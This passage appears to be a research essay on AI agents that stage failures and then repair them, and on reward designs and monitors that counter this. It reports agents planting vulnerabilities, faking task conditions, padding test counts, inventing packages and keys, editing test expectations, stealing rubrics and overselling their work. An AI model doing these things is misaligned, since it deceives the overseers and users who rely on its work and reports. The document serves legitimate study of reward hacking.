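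Anthropic also doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the model planted. It classes the behaviour as "clearly dishonest", and says that all behaviour of that kind appeared in less than 0.0002% of the model's completions. Most completions presumably had nothing to do with finding vulnerabilities, so the model may have planted them in a much larger share of the tasks where it had the chance. The automated system may also have missed some cases. Anthropic found no clear instance in the final version of the model.

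In a separate test, testers gave the final version of Claude Mythos Preview tasks on a computer that they had altered to make the requested route impossible. When they asked it to add a tag to a Git issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) that did not exist, it sometimes created the issue and then tagged it. The testers wanted it to ask what to do instead. This resembles the maintenance program that opens a fault report in order to close it, but the model did not damage or repair anything. It faked the conditions of the task so that it could appear to complete it. It did this sort of thing less often than two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

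### Easy tests for a compiler

A developer's account, *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, describes an agent that raised its score by adding tests for work it could already do. The developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to write a compiler for the programming language C. In the prompt, the developer told the agent that its "reward signal" was the number of passing tests divided by the total number of tests. The agent could add tests to the total.

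At one point, 341 of 348 tests passed, or 98.0%. The remaining seven exposed real bugs and missing features, and the agent described each bug as about a day's work. It skipped these tests and kept adding others that it could pass. Passing one of the seven would have raised the score to 342 out of 348, or about 98.3%. Adding 58 passing tests would have produced the same score, because seven failures out of 406 is the same proportion as six out of 348. If the new tests are easy enough, writing 58 of them is less work than fixing one hard bug.

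The compiler's bugs already existed, and the agent only made failures a smaller share of the total by adding easy tests. This is reward hacking, but it isn't a staged failure. Adding bugs that it knew how to fix would have been closer to one, but the score gave the agent no reason to do that, because a test counts the same whether or not it has ever failed.

The reward was also only a line in the prompt, and no training took place, so the agent was following, or exploiting, an instruction. The evidence about its motive is fairly weak. When the developer first asked why it was adding tests, it said it wanted to cover more of the language, which is a legitimate reason. It admitted to gaming the score only after the developer told it to look at the numerator, the denominator and the list of skipped tests. A language model may agree with an accusation because it is plausible. The skipped tests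 are better evidence, since they show the agent avoided the hard work, whatever its reason. After the conversation, it stopped adding tests and fixed the bugs.

The developer had considered forbidding changes to the tests once they were written, but Gemini, Google's language model, advised against it on the grounds that some early tests would be wrong and need rewriting. An agent often has good reasons to change or add tests, which complicates any reward based on them. For example, many programmers deliberately write a test before the feature it checks, so that the test fails at first. A reward for newly passing tests would always count completing the feature as a repair.

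### Repairs that did not last

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can get software running again after it fails in use. Each of its 20 tasks runs a realistic application, such as a chat service or an online shop, under a steady load of simulated users. The benchmark introduces one or more faults, and the agent has an hour to find and repair them. Fu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and agent software, for a total of 3,000 runs.

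The agent passes only if its repair is safe and the service then works well under new traffic. To check safety, a program confirms that the agent has damaged no protected data and changed nothing outside its permitted scope, and it may also restart the service or trigger the fault again. Some earlier benchmarks used weaker checks. Fu and colleagues say that ITBench, for example, treats an incident as resolved when its alert clears, so an agent could pass by making the alert clear temporarily.

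In 782 of 1,948 failed repair attempts, the agent's change was in place when it said it had finished, but did not survive a restart or the next time the fault was triggered. Most of these were probably mistakes. An agent can easily change a setting in a running program without realising that the program will go back to the old value when it restarts.

Fu and colleagues also looked for agents that did such things on purpose. They asked another language model, GPT-6 Astra, to read the records and score each attempt from 0 to 1 for suspicious behaviour. Attempts that scored at least 0.85 typically involved a strategy for passing the checks without making the intended repair. In one, the agent intentionally chose a temporary recovery over a durable fix. Other high-scoring attempts used different strategies, so the number of high scores is not the number of temporary repairs. An agent's intent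 is also harder to judge than whether its repair failed, and Fu and colleagues warn that different judges agreed poorly in some cases.

Even a deliberate temporary repair would not be a staged failure here, because the benchmark introduced the faults. The agent also gets no reward when a fault comes back. But if a company rewarded an agent for every alert it cleared, the agent would keep earning reward from a repair that failed at each restart. It would be letting a problem return, like the robot that mops under a dripping tap. This could be hard to catch, because the agent would have done some real work each time.

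Some agents did cause new problems. In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 966 passed. In 329 of the rest, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept changing things after making the right repair. For example, 38 agents corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it too far, which lost them the whole reward. Agents that made no further changes after a full repair passed about 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. The difference may be partly because agents kept working when they could see that something was still wrong.

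### Packages that agents invented

Most programs depend on packages, which are software written by other people. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studies what agents do when they have no legitimate way to get a package. Matter built four small projects that each needed such a package. One package, for instance, was on a private server that required a password. The agent had to set up the project so that its tests would run, and the honest answer was to report that this could not be done.

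Most agents wrote a fake package instead. It had the right name and enough code for the tests to pass, but it did not do what the real package does. SetupX, a project setup system running on the model Qwen3.5 Plus, did this in all 16 runs in which the prompt had no rule against it. Matter then added a rule that forbade the agent to write its own replacement and told it to report the problem. The agent still wrote a fake package in 15 of 24 runs, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

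Matter made the packages unavailable, and the agents faked a repair. The first condition for a staged failure does not hold, because the agents did not create the problem. SetupX counted most of these fake repairs as successful, even though it has separate agents that are supposed to look for faults in the setup.

Other experiments in the same report suggest that agents prefer a real repair when they can make one. Matter removed a component from each of three projects, and SetupX recovered all three from public sources. In a fourth project, the tests needed a secret key that was not available anywhere. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, then made one up. It also wrote a replacement package that returned the invented key, and it changed the test's expected result to match.

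Changing the prompt could also change the behaviour. In a simpler system that Matter built for the purpose, neither of the two models tested cheated in any of 16 runs once it had a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Repo2Run, another setup system, needed the same measures plus a prompt that put less emphasis on passing the tests. This suggests that pressure to make the tests pass was part of the cause. Rewarding each successful setup would probably add to that pressure, but an agent on these projects would not need to create a problem because it already had one to solve.

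### What wider studies have looked for

If agents often planted bugs in order to fix them, we might expect broader studies of cheating to report it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveys recent cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Several cases come from METR, which tests AI models. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks, using various methods to steal the grading rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. The survey also cites a study by Cursor, a coding software company, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. Cursor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out.

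None of the cases in the survey involves an agent that planted a bug and then repaired it. This is to be expected if agents cheat in ways that earn reward. When the reward depends on whether the final code passes, an agent can gain by finding the answer or tampering with the grader, but adding a bug only makes the code less likely to pass. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what agents would do if they were rewarded for each repair.

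*Coding or Cheating?* tested a group of models on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer from the project's history or from other files on the computer. The agents could read the code but not edit it, so the study could not have found an agent planting a bug.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, is more relevant because it covers real work. It examines 8,600 sessions between coding agents and users, taken from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of agents. A language model judged whether the agent in each session oversold its work, making it sound better or more thoroughly checked than it was, and whether the agent weakened a review or monitoring process without permission. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of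 the SWE-chat sessions, and severe weakening of review or monitoring in 1.9%.

Transluce did not set out to measure planted bugs, and its method could easily miss them. The judge checks for overselling by comparing what the agent tells the user with the evidence in the session. If an agent adds a bug, removes it, and reports that it fixed a bug and all the tests pass, its report will match the code and the test results. The judge would have to notice that the agent had written the bug itself, and then work out whether it had done so by accident.

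## What happens when a system is trained to make the problems it then solves?

An agent learns little from problems that it always solves or never solves. People can supply problems of intermediate difficulty, but they work slowly, and a fixed set becomes too easy as the agent improves. Some researchers therefore train a second agent, or a second role for the same model, to make problems for the first. This maker is supposed to create problems. For example, one robot policy pulls a peg out so that another can practise putting it in. Whether the problems are useful depends on how the maker is rewarded.

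### Too easy or impossible

If the maker earns a point whenever the solver succeeds, it does best with problems so trivial that the solver never fails. If the maker instead earns a point whenever the solver fails, it does best with problems that nobody could solve. The solver learns nothing in either case.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) describe an adversary that builds mazes for an agent to solve. The adversary places the agent, then a goal, then up to 50 wall blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. The agent has to find the goal while seeing only the squares near it. When the adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's score, so it gained when the agent failed, it built mazes with unreachable goals. Agents trained on these mazes learned to solve routes no longer than those solved by agents trained on random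 mazes.

The same thing happened with a simulated hopping robot, whose joints the adversary could push. Dennis and colleagues at first limited the adversary to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there.

### Rewarding the gap between two players

Dennis and colleagues' solution is a method called PAIRED, which adds a second player. The *protagonist* is the agent they want to train, and the *antagonist* is on the adversary's side. Both attempt each maze several times, and the adversary earns

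antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score

This difference in scores approximates *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score. In an impossible maze, both players score zero, so the adversary earns nothing. In a trivial maze, both score well, so the adversary earns little or nothing. It is rewarded only for a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist handles worse.

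A bonus for speed steers the adversary towards the easier of these mazes. A player that reaches the goal after M of the T steps allowed scores 1 − 0.9M/T. If the limit is 250 steps, the antagonist scores 0.91 for a 25-step route and 0.55 for a 125-step route. If the protagonist fails at both, the adversary earns more from the short route. The adversary therefore earns the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the gap closes and the adversary must find harder ones.

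Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches a point where none of the three agents can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze the adversary could build. Training may never reach that point, but PAIRED still did well in practice. Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the purely hostile adversary solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

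The method depends on the adversary finding a solvable maze early on. In a version where the adversary chose the contents of each grid square in turn, the average length of the routes that agents solved fell from about 15 steps to about 2. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Both players score zero on those, so the adversary gets no signal about how to create a gap between their scores.

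### An adversary that appeared to take sides

The adversary can also widen the gap by treating the two players differently. It cannot do this in a maze, because both players face the same walls. But Dharna and colleagues describe an unsuccessful attempt to use PAIRED on a simulated robot, where the adversary could change a joint's resistance as the robot moved. The adversary appeared to tell the players apart. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist.

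The researchers did not establish how it did this. The two players may have begun to move differently, so that the adversary could tell from the robot's position and speed which of them was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognise. Dharna and colleagues call the behaviour collusion, but the difference in forces could have arisen without any help from the antagonist.

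In the published experiment with the hopping robot, the adversary was much less able to favour one player, because it observed only the time step and both players received the same forces. PAIRED worked in this setting. The task remained solvable, and the trained robots coped better with changes in mass and friction than robots trained against the hostile adversary. This suggests that the failed version went wrong partly because its adversary could observe the robot, although nobody has reported a test that changed only that.

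The fault is similar to that of the bonus for improving on a first answer. Both reward the difference between two scores, which grows when the higher score rises but also when the lower one falls. This was not a staged failure, because the adversary earned nothing for a repair.

### One model that breaks software and repairs it

In software, a single model can play both roles. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) give Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model from Meta, a sandboxed copy of a real software project. As the maker, the model works out how to run the project's tests, introduces a bug, and removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal it. As the solver, it receives the broken project and the missing tests, which show what the code should do.

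Before the solver sees a bug, a program checks it:

- The maker's test script has to work, and enough tests have to pass on the original code.
- The bug has to change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail.
- The weakened tests have to hide some of those failures.
- Every changed file has to contribute to the bug. The program restores the files one at a time and rejects the bug if restoring any of them fixes no test.

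Every accepted bug has at least one repair, because the original code passed the tests. The original code shows that the problem has a solution, as the antagonist does in PAIRED.

The solver then makes several attempts, typically eight. If s is the share that succeed, the maker's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails a check
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

Each of the solver's attempts earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if any fails, so its average reward is 2s − 1. With eight attempts, the rewards are:

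| Successful attempts | Maker's reward | Solver's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.775 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 1 |

The maker earns most when exactly one attempt succeeds, but it would be unwise to aim for that. If the solver has a one-in-eight chance on each attempt, all eight fail about a third of the time, and the maker loses 0.8. For a bug that the solver repairs with probability p, the maker's average reward is

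1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The maker's average reward peaks at 0.37, when the solver's chance of repairing the bug, p, is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target for p at around 0.2. A bug that the solver repairs only one time in 20 gives the maker an average reward of −0.28, so the risk of making an unsolvable bug discourages it from making the hardest ones.

Wei and colleagues adapted their rule from *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one model both makes and solves small programming puzzles. To solve one, it must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code supplies the right answer. The maker earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. Multiplying this reward by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 gives Wei and colleagues' reward for a valid bug.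 The two rules therefore rank valid problems in the same order and differ only in how much worse it is to make an invalid one.

Both systems improved at tasks that the maker had not written. In *Absolute Zero*, coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Wei and colleagues' model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real programming problems described in ordinary English, which the model never saw in its self-made training tasks. Throughout training, it also scored higher on both benchmarks than a copy trained on problems and tests that people had written. The measurement error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so a small lead at only one moment in training would mean little.

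### How much did the maker's reward matter?

These gains seem to owe little to the opposition between maker and solver. Wei and colleagues also trained a version in which the maker earned +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, however the solver fared, and it did almost as well. They suggest that the maker can learn very little about what made a bug hard from one noisy number based on eight attempts.

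The maker's instructions made a clearer difference. When prompted only to introduce bugs, the maker tended to change a single line, for example by setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned little from fixing these bugs. Training went better when the maker was told to remove large pieces of code, and better still when it was sometimes told to undo past changes from the project's history.

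A model trained only to repair bugs saved from the early part of another run did worse than one that kept making new bugs. A model trained only to make bugs got worse at solving problems.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports partly different results from Wei and colleagues on the reward. Its maker writes mathematical optimisation problems together with code for them, and its reward is the product of three scores, for validity, correct code and structure. An invalid problem therefore earns nothing, however interesting its structure. Training went worse with a simple two-valued reward, which had been nearly good enough for Wei and colleagues. However, the three-part reward also beat one based on how often the solver succeeded, and for Wei and colleagues' maker, using the success rate was only slightly better than ignoring the solver. Their maker may need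 less guidance because it starts from a real project, which already has plenty of structure.

### How a maker could cheat

Wei and colleagues report no exploit by the maker, but they describe several that could work in theory. In the most direct one, the maker adds code that fails at random, at a rate it chooses, and scrambles the whole project so that the solver cannot find the cause. The maker then controls how often the solver succeeds, no matter how skilled the solver becomes. *Absolute Zero* checks that a program gives the same result each time, which would stop the simplest version. Wei and colleagues note that the maker could get around such a check by making failure depend on the exact text of the solver's code. Because that text differs between attempts, the outcome would still look random.

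They doubt this kind of cheating can be ruled out while the maker can write any program. But a maker might need to understand its own training to invent such a trick, and these models may not understand theirs.

A less inventive maker could get stuck on one kind of difficulty. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the maker can keep adding digits, so that the solver keeps failing at the right rate but learns nothing else. In software, the maker could hide the same type of bug more and more deeply, or chain together several moderately hard problems and require the solver to get them all right.

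There is some evidence for a milder form of this. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) also trains one model to break and fix programs, and finds that rewards based only on unit tests can make the bugs less realistic as training continues. It addresses this by tying the maker to a reference collection of bugs. Wei and colleagues likewise recommend starting from varied real projects and advise against letting the maker stray far from its original instructions. This is unusual in reinforcement learning, where the aim is normally to optimise more. They want the maker to learn to pass the checks and judge difficulty roughly, but to stop well short of its best strategy.

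Other recent methods change the reward or limit what it can affect. *G-Zero* (2026) trains a maker to write a question with a hint, and rewards the maker when the hint shifts the solver's response. A maker could force a shift by writing a long hint, so the designers subtract 0.03 points for every 100 characters beyond the first 200, and also penalise repetition. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a gate that controls which of the maker's tasks are used to train the solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the usual reward for difficulty with one based on where a task moves the solver. This is closer to what the designers want, since a task can be hard without teaching the solver anything useful.

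The solver can cheat too. It could look up the original code in the project's history, so Wei and colleagues delete the history first. They also restore the test files before grading, in case the solver has altered them. The solver sees the tests, so it could still write code that passes them and does nothing else useful. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they recommend keeping some tests hidden in future.

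### What if both roles earned a reward for every repair?

The maker in Wei and colleagues' system damages only a copy of a project, and the system records exactly what the maker changed. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, planted vulnerabilities that nobody had asked for and hid their origin. The rewards matter at least as much as the openness, and in Wei and colleagues' system the maker gains nothing from an easy repair.

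Suppose the designers instead rewarded the maker with s, the share of attempts that succeed. A bug that the solver always repairs would earn the maker 1 and the solver an average of 1, while a bug that it repairs one time in four would earn them 0.25 and −0.5. Both roles would then do best with the easiest bug that passes the checks. The maker could still meet the required minimum number of changed files and broken tests by deleting one obvious line from each file. The records would show a long series of real bugs and successful repairs, but the solver would have stopped learning. If a model with these rewards worked on live software, it would be creating bugs that nobody wanted in order to be rewarded for fixing them.

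Opposed rewards do not prevent this by themselves when one model plays both roles. If the model attempted to repair each bug eight times, and training credited the sum of all nine rewards to every step, the model would get 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 points for a bug it always repairs and −6 + 0.775, or about −5.2, for a bug it repairs only once. It would therefore score highest by making trivial bugs, even though the maker's own reward penalises them. Wei and colleagues avoid this by scoring each role separately. The maker's reward depends on the bug it made, and each repair attempt is rewarded only for its own result.

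Preventing staged failures may not require opposing the maker's reward to the solver's. In the version where any valid bug earned +1, the maker's reward did not depend on how hard the bug was or whether it was repaired, so the maker had no incentive to stage a failure for the sake of the repair.

One part of the system comes close to a staged failure. When the solver fails to repair a bug, its faulty code can become a new bug, and the solver gets another set of attempts. It can therefore earn rewards for repairing damage it caused. This is safe because the failed attempt earns −1 and gets no credit for later rewards. If training did count those rewards, a solver that failed once and then repaired the result in all eight new attempts would earn 7 points, compared with 1 for getting the original repair right.

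## Which reward designs remove the incentive, and what do they cost?

In the self-play systems, training scores each repair attempt separately, so a model gains nothing by failing first. A robot or coding agent that works through one long episode lacks this protection, so its designer has to change the reward itself. The five main ways to do this all work in theory for the robot with the bin, but each requires measuring something that may be hard to measure.

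### Scoring the state instead of the repair

The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding repairs. A robot that earns a point for each time step that the floor is clean gains nothing by tipping over the bin.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents that keep building on their own code over many steps. After most steps, a verifying program gives 1 if the code passes every check and 0 otherwise. Most of these programs also re-test what worked after earlier steps, so an agent generally cannot pass a step by breaking earlier work. When the task is to make the code faster, the reward is

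c × v

where c is 1 if the code still gives correct outputs, including in functions the agent sped up earlier, and v is 1 if the speed-up beats that of a reference solution. The starting point for such a comparison matters. If a designer measured each speed-up against the agent's own code from the step before, an agent could write slow code early on and earn reward later for speeding it up. The state measure would have turned back into a reward for repairs.

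This remedy may give the learner less guidance. In *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents*, Chaplot (2021) trained an agent to play *Doom*, a shooting game in which the score is the number of opponents killed minus the number of suicides. An agent rewarded only with the score had to find an opponent, aim, and hit it with a slow rocket before it received any reward, which made learning very difficult. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training language models on long tasks also tends to stall or collapse when rewards are sparse and hard to verify. A state measure doesn't have to be sparse, since a designer can score the robot's floor at every step, but it provides little guidance on tasks where nobody can score unfinished work.

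The designer also has to measure the right state. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the cleaning robot might pour bleach down the drain if it were judged by how much bleach it uses.

Even when the reward measures the outcome accurately, agents can cheat in other ways. When the StarCraft researchers first trained agents without shaping rewards, the reward rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Dharna and colleagues recount that watching the battles showed otherwise. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, so that the game's own fairly competent program took over and fought for them. These agents had no reason to let enemy shields regrow, but they hadn't learned to fight either. The researchers fixed this by changing how the boundary worked, without changing the reward.

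### Charging for damage

If an agent has to be rewarded for repairs, the designer can take away an equal amount of reward for damage. Chaplot eventually added rewards and penalties of this kind to the *Doom* agent. Its fighting component earned reward for picking up health packs, weapons and ammunition, and lost reward whenever it lost health, whether to an opponent or by walking on lava. The *Pokémon Red* agent that kept fighting Zubats had no such penalty.

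A penalty for losing health may still be too small to remove the incentive, because it is on a different scale from the reward. Suppose a health pack earns 1 point however much health it restores, the agent loses 0.02 points for each unit of health lost, and packs work only on an injured player. An agent that walked onto lava, lost 10 units and then picked up a pack would gain 0.8 points. The designer can avoid this by making the reward for each unit regained equal to the penalty for each unit lost, so that losing 10 and regaining 10 always cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Chaplot reports no deliberate injuries, but also no comparison without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty prevented any.

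Penalties can make an agent too cautious. An early version of the *Doom* agent fired all the time, even without a target. With a small penalty for using ammunition it kept firing, and with a large one it never fired at all. Chaplot concluded that the agent could not reliably tell when an opponent was on the screen, in which case no penalty could have taught it when to fire. Also training the network to recognise opponents raised its best ratio of kills to deaths from below 2 to above 4. The improved agent still lost reward for firing, but it could now tell when a shot was worth the penalty.

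A clumsy cleaning robot could become timid in the same way. Suppose it earns 8 points, after subtracting the effort, for clearing a spill it didn't cause. One time in ten, it knocks over a bin on the way and clears that up too, for another 7 points. If the penalty for causing a spill is 10 points, the robot averages 8 + 0.7 − 1 = 7.7 points each time it sets out to clear a spill, so it keeps working. If a cautious designer raises the penalty to 100, the average falls to 8 + 0.7 − 10 = −1.3, and the robot scores highest by leaving every spill on the floor.

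A penalty for causing damage also works only if somebody notices the damage. If the designer detects a fraction q of the spills that the robot causes, the break-even penalty for tipping the bin rises from 6 points to 6/q, which is 30 points if the designer notices one spill in five. The robot can lower q by tipping bins where no camera can see them and then cleaning up in full view. One way to prevent this is to use the same measurement for damage and repair. For example, if a single test run shows which tests have broken and which have started to pass, a coding agent that hides the breakage also loses the reward for the repair.

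When nobody can list the possible kinds of damage in advance, a designer can penalise the agent for drifting from earlier good behaviour, as SCoRe does with a model's first answers.

### Paying once, or capping the total

Staging earns the most reward when the agent can repeat it, so a designer may reward each problem only once. Dharna and colleagues observe that rewarding a player for collecting items along a path seems reasonable, but becomes a trap if the items reappear. If each target in *CoastRunners* had given its reward only once, the boat would have earned nothing for circling the lagoon again.

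Rewarding an agent only once for each problem requires a rule for deciding whether two problems are the same. For the *Pokémon Red* agent that watched flowers and water, a program applied this kind of rule by comparing each screen with those the agent had already seen. The animation kept producing screens that counted as new until the designer required a bigger difference between screens.

A reward for repairs would need a similar threshold, which would be harder to set. A coding agent could break a different line each time and present each break as a new bug. If the designer responds by treating all bugs in the same function as one, the agent earns nothing for fixing a second real bug there.

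If the designer caps the total number of rewarded repairs, there is no need to decide which problems count as the same. In a 400-step shift with a real spill every 20 steps on average, the designer might reward at most 20 repairs. On a quiet day with 12 real spills, the robot can stage 8 more and gain 48 points. On a busy day with 28, it has no reason to clear the last 8. The cap limits how much damage the robot does, but the robot still gains points by staging spills unless real ones use up the whole cap.

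### Paying only for problems from outside

A designer can withhold the reward for solving any problem that the agent caused. This is easy when the designer plants the faults, as in the *Incident-Arena* tests, because the designer has a complete list of what needs repairing. In other settings, someone has to find out where each problem came from.

Software projects already keep suitable records, since Git stores each change as a "commit" linked to the commits before it. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, uses these links to check whether a bug was already there in the version under study. The judge must identify the commit that introduced the faulty code, then run a Git command that shows whether this commit came before that version. The verdict is invalid if the judge paraphrases the command's output instead of quoting it.

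Checking earlier commits for a reported vulnerability could have exposed the ones that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview planted and reported, because those commits would not have contained them. This check would fail if the agent could rewrite the project's history.

A record of who changed the code is not always enough to identify who caused a problem. *ChainSWE* (2026) gives agents several bugs to fix in sequence in the same project. In one case, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a script that reproduced the second bug but did not fix it. The agent could fix the third bug when it started from code in which the second was properly fixed. When it started from its own code, several tests that had passed before failed after its patch for the third bug. Blaming the latest change would mean blaming a reasonable patch for the agent's earlier failure to fix the second bug.

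That failure was presumably not deliberate, but a reward for solving outside problems would let an agent profit from similar gaps. Suppose the robot leaves a full bin in a busy corridor and somebody knocks it over. The records show a person caused the spill, so the robot earns its 10 points for cleaning it up. The robot therefore has a reason to leave bins in the way and no reason to move one that someone else has left there.

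The rule also affects accidents. A robot that knocks over a bin by mistake earns nothing for clearing up the rubbish, which takes effort, so it does best to leave the rubbish where it is. The designer needs to add a penalty for the mess or a reward for a clean floor.

### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

The designer can compare the result with what would have happened without the agent, called the *baseline*, instead of tracing causes. A robot that clears an existing spill earns its reward because the room would otherwise have stayed dirty. If it tips the bin and sweeps up, it earns nothing, since the room would have been clean anyway.

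Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied how to choose a baseline. They wanted to discourage side effects, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. At each step, their agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how much the two differ, and β sets the size of the penalty.

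Their measure of difference depends on what the agent can still bring about. Let R(s; x) be 1 if the agent is already in state x, less if it needs several steps to get there from s, and 0 if it can never get there. Then

d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Breaking a vase brings a penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it penalised one broken vase as heavily as a hundred.

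One possible baseline is the starting state, but the world changes by itself. In one of the simulated grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it.

Krakovna and colleagues also tried comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline created a new problem, which they call *offsetting*. In another grid world, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Agents with this baseline often took the vase off, collected the points, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

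The agent puts the vase back because the penalty is measured against a baseline in which the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. A safe vase differs from that baseline, so the agent keeps losing points until the episode ends. If the penalty is 2 points per step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 30 points by leaving the vase safe. If it puts the vase back, it soon stops losing points, and it keeps its 50-point reward either way.

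Offsetting resembles a staged failure because the agent brings back a problem it has just solved. However, the agent breaks the vase to escape a penalty, not to earn a second reward. Agents with no side-effect penalty nearly always left the vase safe, so the penalty caused the damage it was meant to prevent.

The paper's solution is to compare each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step alone. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the penalty stops. In results averaged over 20 training runs, every version of the penalty that used this *stepwise* baseline avoided offsetting. Some versions also avoided it with the older baseline, mainly those that ignored any change the agent could reverse, because they didn't penalise the rescue and so left no penalty to offset.

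Comparing outcomes only one step ahead would miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures, one after the agent's action and one after a step of inaction, with the agent doing nothing more in either, and compare them.

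When the reward is for repair, the stepwise baseline has a weakness that did not matter in these experiments. Once the robot has tipped the bin, doing nothing would leave rubbish on the floor, so sweeping it up counts as an improvement. The designer therefore still has to make the penalty for tipping the bin as large as the reward for sweeping up.

A baseline that starts before the robot's first action avoids this, because the room would have stayed clean. But if the designer scores the floor at each step and subtracts the score it would have had without the robot, the robot can't change the amount subtracted, so the best policy is the same as if the designer had scored only the state. The comparison measures the robot's contribution more fairly but adds no protection.

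Baselines also take a lot of computation. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator and measured reachability between all pairs of states, which would not be practical in a much larger world. They also point out that doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the penalty may not count coffee that the agent spills while driving. A maintenance agent could exploit this by making a service depend on its constant attention. Doing nothing would then bring the service down, so every routine action would appear to prevent an outage.

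In software, researchers can actually run the alternative. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, which runs each later task twice, once from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with an agent's. The difference in results shows how much the agent's changes helped or hindered later work. The results suggest that tests which always start from developers' code overstate what agents can sustain on their own. Because the baseline is competent human work, it avoids the winding-road problem. However, each task must be run twice, and new work has no human version for comparison.

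### Catching staged failures that the reward still allows

These remedies all leave gaps, so designers also need to look for staged failures directly. Inspecting the final result is little help, because an agent that has repaired its own damage leaves everything in order. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that, for reward hacking in general, only the *trajectory*, the full record of what the agent did, shows how it obtained its reward. The paper introduces HackBench, which tests whether a monitor can pick out the individual commands an agent used to cheat. Catching a staged failure takes this level of detail, since the evidence may be one command that broke something long before the repair.

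The trajectory may not be enough to detect cheating either. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, the trajectory and the outcome, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than random guessing. It had not seen the grader's code or the records of what reached the grader. For staged failures, the most useful extra record would probably be test results from a program that the agent cannot control and that runs the tests after every change.

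*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that Alibaba's Qwen Team used during training. The monitor checks each run's commands, edits and network access against a list of known tricks, such as looking up the original fix online, and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stage of training, another agent reads a sample of runs and adds any new tricks to the list. Averaged over three sets of programming tasks, the share of attempts that passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, so the monitored model would have seemed worse to someone who saw only the test results.

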